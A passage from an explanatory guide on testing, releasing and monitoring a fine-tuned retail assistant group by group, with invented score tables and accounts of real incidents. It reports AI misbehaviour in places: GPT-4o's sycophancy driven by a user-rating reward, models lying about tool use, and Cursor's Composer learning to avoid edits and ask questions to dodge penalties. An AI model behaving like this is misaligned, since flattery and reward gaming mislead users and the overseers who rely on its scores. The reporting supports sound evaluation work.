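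Next, the retailer should list its intended users and group them by anything likely to change what they ask or which answer is right. Their relation to the company matters, and their age, language and experience of shopping online may too. Old customer service emails make useful test requests because customers wrote them before the assistant existed. Customers should also judge the replies.

### Testing and deciding group by group

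The retailer then keeps some users and some types of instruction out of the training data entirely, and scores the base model and the fine-tuned one on each combination of seen and unseen users and instruction types. It should set the minimum acceptable score before seeing any results. In this invented example, the minimum is 70 out of 100.

| Test set | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Decision |
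|---|---|---|---|
| New staff, familiar requests | 60 | 78 | Release |
| Customers, familiar requests | 60 | 74 | Release in stages |
| Customers, new requests | 58 | 61 | Pass to a person and collect more data |
| Customers writing in Welsh | 72 | 64 | Use the base model |

The minimum alone would have ruled out the fine-tuned model for Welsh, but only the comparison shows that the retailer already has a better model, assuming the base model was a working assistant before fine-tuning. The third decision also depends on software that can recognise an unfamiliar request, which the retailer has to test too.

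### When the mix of users changes

An overall score can fall even if the assistant serves every group as well as before. Suppose an assistant scores 85 with experienced users and 60 with novices.

| | Score | Share of users in the test | Share after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced users | 85 | 90% | 40% |
| Novices | 60 | 10% | 60% |
| Overall score | | 82.5 | 70 |

The forecast for any mix is the sum of each group's score multiplied by its share of users:

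overall score = Σ share(g) · score(g), summed over groups g

If the retailer knows roughly who will visit its website, it can predict the fall to 70 before launch. If the score is then 66, the change in the mix of users explains 12.5 of the 16.5 lost points, and something else must explain the other 4. For example, the novices among the public may be less experienced than those in the test.

Reweighting also makes the forecast depend heavily on a few people. If the test had 200 users, the 20 novices among them now determine 60% of the forecast.

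An untested group has no score to put into the formula. Suppose 40% of the public are experienced users, 40% are novices and 20% write in a second language, and the retailer never tested that last group. The first two groups contribute 34 and 24 points to the overall score. The third could contribute anything from 0 to 20, so the total could be anywhere from 58 to 78. More tests with the first two groups wouldn't narrow that range. If the score is the percentage of requests handled successfully, testing one request from each of 50 people in the third group would narrow the range to about 6 points.

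### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI uses recent conversations with users to forecast how a new model will behave after release (*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026). It removes the old model's last response from each conversation, has the new model write another, and counts unwanted behaviours in the new responses, such as lying about the use of a tool. After release, it checks the forecasts against real traffic.

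When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's older tests on deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same. Its worst forecast was 21 times too low.

Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the test software and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, caused by changes in what people asked. However, they compared successive versions of the same service, whose users probably changed little. When they replayed public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

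The retailer could replay its customer service emails in the same way. Replaying staff requests would show how a new version responds to staff, but would be weak evidence of how it responds to customers. The method also tests only the next response, so it can't show whether a customer would have understood that response.

### Choosing what to improve

The pattern of scores suggests where more work would help.

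| What the tests show | What to try | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One group does badly even on familiar requests | Data from more people in that group | Recruiting and paying them |
| Every group does worse on new kinds of request | More kinds of instruction, with fewer examples of each | Writing and checking varied examples |
| People in a group want different answers and choose consistently | A few questions for each new user | Users' time and privacy |
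| The personalised version does worse than the shared one | The shared version | Some individual tastes go unmet |

For a fixed number of examples, it is usually better to sample more people than to collect more examples from each, as in the handwriting experiment. More examples per person can still help a shared model, as they did in the Reddit summary test by Bose and colleagues. Collecting another hundred examples from a willing employee is also easier than recruiting a customer who has never contacted the company.

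### Asking, guessing and falling back

When the right answer depends on who is asking, the assistant can ask or guess. Suppose a user needs ten seconds to answer a clarifying question, while a wrong guess wastes five minutes. Asking saves time on average if the chance of a wrong guess is above 10/300, or about 3%. If nine in ten people who ask how to cancel an order are customers, always giving the customer's answer would be wrong 10% of the time, so the assistant should ask. It doesn't need to ask someone who has logged in to a customer account.

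Longer-lasting preferences, such as a taste for brief replies, take several answers to learn, and the assistant can use the shared version until then. The retailer can't tell from one customer's choices when to switch to the personalised version. If the personalised version predicts 71% of a person's choices and the shared version predicts 61%, the personalised version would get one more right out of ten on average, but chance typically moves that difference by about two in either direction.

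The retailer should therefore set the rule using many test users together. It can give the personalised version two, five or ten answers from each of them and find the point at which it reliably beats the shared version. A gradual rule avoids a sudden change in the assistant's manner:

score = [n/(n + k)] · personalised score + [k/(n + k)] · shared score

Here n is the number of answers the person has given, and k controls how quickly the assistant comes to rely on them. With k = 5, the personalised score has no weight at first, half the weight after five answers and three-quarters after 15. The retailer can choose k by trying several values on the test users.

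The team should also test the fallback. The shared reward model that Zhang and He tested did no better than chance at choosing titles for academic papers.

Personalisation also creates a record of someone's tastes, which can be sensitive even if it is only a few numbers. For example, a strong preference for replies that mention prayer suggests that the person is religious. Letting customers see, correct and delete their profile would reduce the risk and let them fix wrong guesses. The retailer can also limit guesses to changing things like tone, where a mistake is a minor annoyance, and keep them from affecting delivery charges, which should not depend on how someone writes.

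### Releasing in stages

Staged release limits how many people a fault can affect. The retailer might start with staff, then invite customers from each group, then give the new version to a small random share of visitors. Each later stage partly makes up for a weakness in the one before. Staff know the company's vocabulary, for instance, and customers who accept an invitation are probably more patient than those who don't.

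The early stages work only if testers use the version that the public will get. In March and April 2026, three separate changes made Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, worse for some users. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that neither internal use nor Anthropic's tests reproduced the problems at first. According to InfoQ (2026), one reason was that staff were using different builds from the public. Anthropic has since promised that more staff will use the exact public version, and that it will add gradual rollouts and waiting periods for changes that might make the model less capable.

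None of the three changes involved fine-tuning, but any team could face the problem they caused. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked inconsistent and were hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback. One change, an instruction to keep replies short, had passed weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic found a 3% drop only after running a broader set of tests.

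A small trial with real users can also miss a fault if it measures the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in the standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of people used the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

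OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update the day after it began, which left little time to learn from the first users. It recognised the problem within another two days and began restoring the old version the next day, which took around 24 hours. It then decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the measurements look good, and that it would give some updates to volunteers first. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had acknowledged that one default can't suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. But its later, longer account gives no results for separate groups, so outsiders can't tell whether some people disliked the update from the start.

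Early release stages are often too small to reveal a gap between groups. If 5% of 10,000 weekly visitors get the new version, perhaps 50 of those 500 people are over 65. With one request each and a success rate of 70%, the standard error for those 50 is 6.5 percentage points, so a serious drop could easily look like chance. The retailer could give the new version to a larger share of older visitors, although a fault would then affect more of them. It could also wait longer before expanding the release.

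In every group, some people should keep the old version during the same weeks for comparison. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of an unwanted behaviour often varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. If the retailer only compared results before and after the release, it could easily mistake such variation for an effect of the new version. The retailer should also decide in advance how large a drop in any one group will stop the release.

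### Signals from live users

After launch, the retailer can look for signs of trouble in the conversations themselves, but each of the obvious signs is easy to misread.

| Signal | What it may reveal | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased request | The first answer missed the point | Some people rephrase out of habit, and others can't think of another way to ask |
| Abandoned conversation | The person gave up | Satisfied people leave too |
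| Correction or complaint | The answer was wrong | The person has to notice the mistake and be willing to mention it |

Abandonment is especially ambiguous. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for AI agents, treats an abrupt end to a session as a high-confidence sign of dissatisfaction and gives rephrasing less weight. That may suit long technical tasks, but a customer who asks about a delivery charge and then leaves has probably got the answer.

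Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 11 people with experience of using chatbots for complex tasks and five without. The experienced users often rephrased a request or started a new conversation. Giving up was especially common among the inexperienced ones, some of whom hadn't known that they could tell the chatbot what was wrong. With so few people the pattern is only suggestive, but it means that a group with few complaints isn't necessarily a satisfied one. An invented example shows how far complaints could mislead the retailer:

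| | Conversations that fail | Failures that lead to a complaint | Complaints per 100 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced users | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| Novices | 25% | 12% | 3 |

The assistant fails novices two and a half times as often as other users, but if the retailer looked only at complaints, it would conclude that the assistant serves novices slightly better.

Users often seem not to complain when an assistant fails. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a language model label 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The model identified some kind of failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. That share is high partly because most of the conversations contained only one user message. In longer conversations, it was 50%. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where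 users can often check the answer.

Newer models also answered 2,000 of the prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most failures were still invisible, but that was almost inevitable because nobody replied to the new answers.

Software that searches for dissatisfaction misses a lot of it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 109 conversations and marked every later message that praised, corrected or rephrased. GPT-4o-mini found 36% of these messages, and 61% of the messages it picked were right. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, compared users' messages with the users' own reports of dissatisfaction. Users reported dissatisfaction in 17.8% of cases, so random flagging would be right that often. The best detector's average precision was up to 15 points higher, so roughly two-thirds of its warnings would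 still be false. Comparing each message with the same person's previous one seemed to help.

Users sometimes keep a setting that doesn't serve them well. After Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, people complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Most users kept the new default, even after the company made the setting more prominent.

It is more reliable to ask a random sample of people in each group whether they got what they needed, and to have others from the same group read a random sample of conversations. This also shows how often a failure leads to a complaint in each group. In the invented example, dividing the complaint rates (4% and 3%) by the shares of failures that lead to complaints (40% and 12%) gives the true failure rates of 10% and 25%. The survey answers will still be biased if dissatisfied people are less likely to respond, so the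 retailer should also check outcomes such as whether the customer phoned the company later that day.

Checking only for false statements would miss most of the problems that leave users dissatisfied. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark built from unsatisfying exchanges with assistants, factual errors accounted for only 6.8% of cases. Long-windedness, misread intentions and unfinished tasks together accounted for 63.8%.

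### Training on live feedback

Using these signals as rewards is riskier than monitoring them, because the model can learn to produce the signals without helping the user. The GPT-4o update included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks it probably contributed to the model's sycophancy, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a model for complying with improper requests.

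Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. A retailer that rewarded its assistant for avoiding complaints might similarly teach it to keep asking customers for more details.

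In an A/B test, Jackson and colleagues found that users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The new version was also about 10% faster, which may explain some of the improvement. The team reports only averages over all users, which could hide worse results for some of them. For example, if both groups had sent dissatisfied follow-ups at the same rate before, a 5.7% fall among 90% of users and a 20% rise among the other 10% would still produce a 3.13% fall overall.
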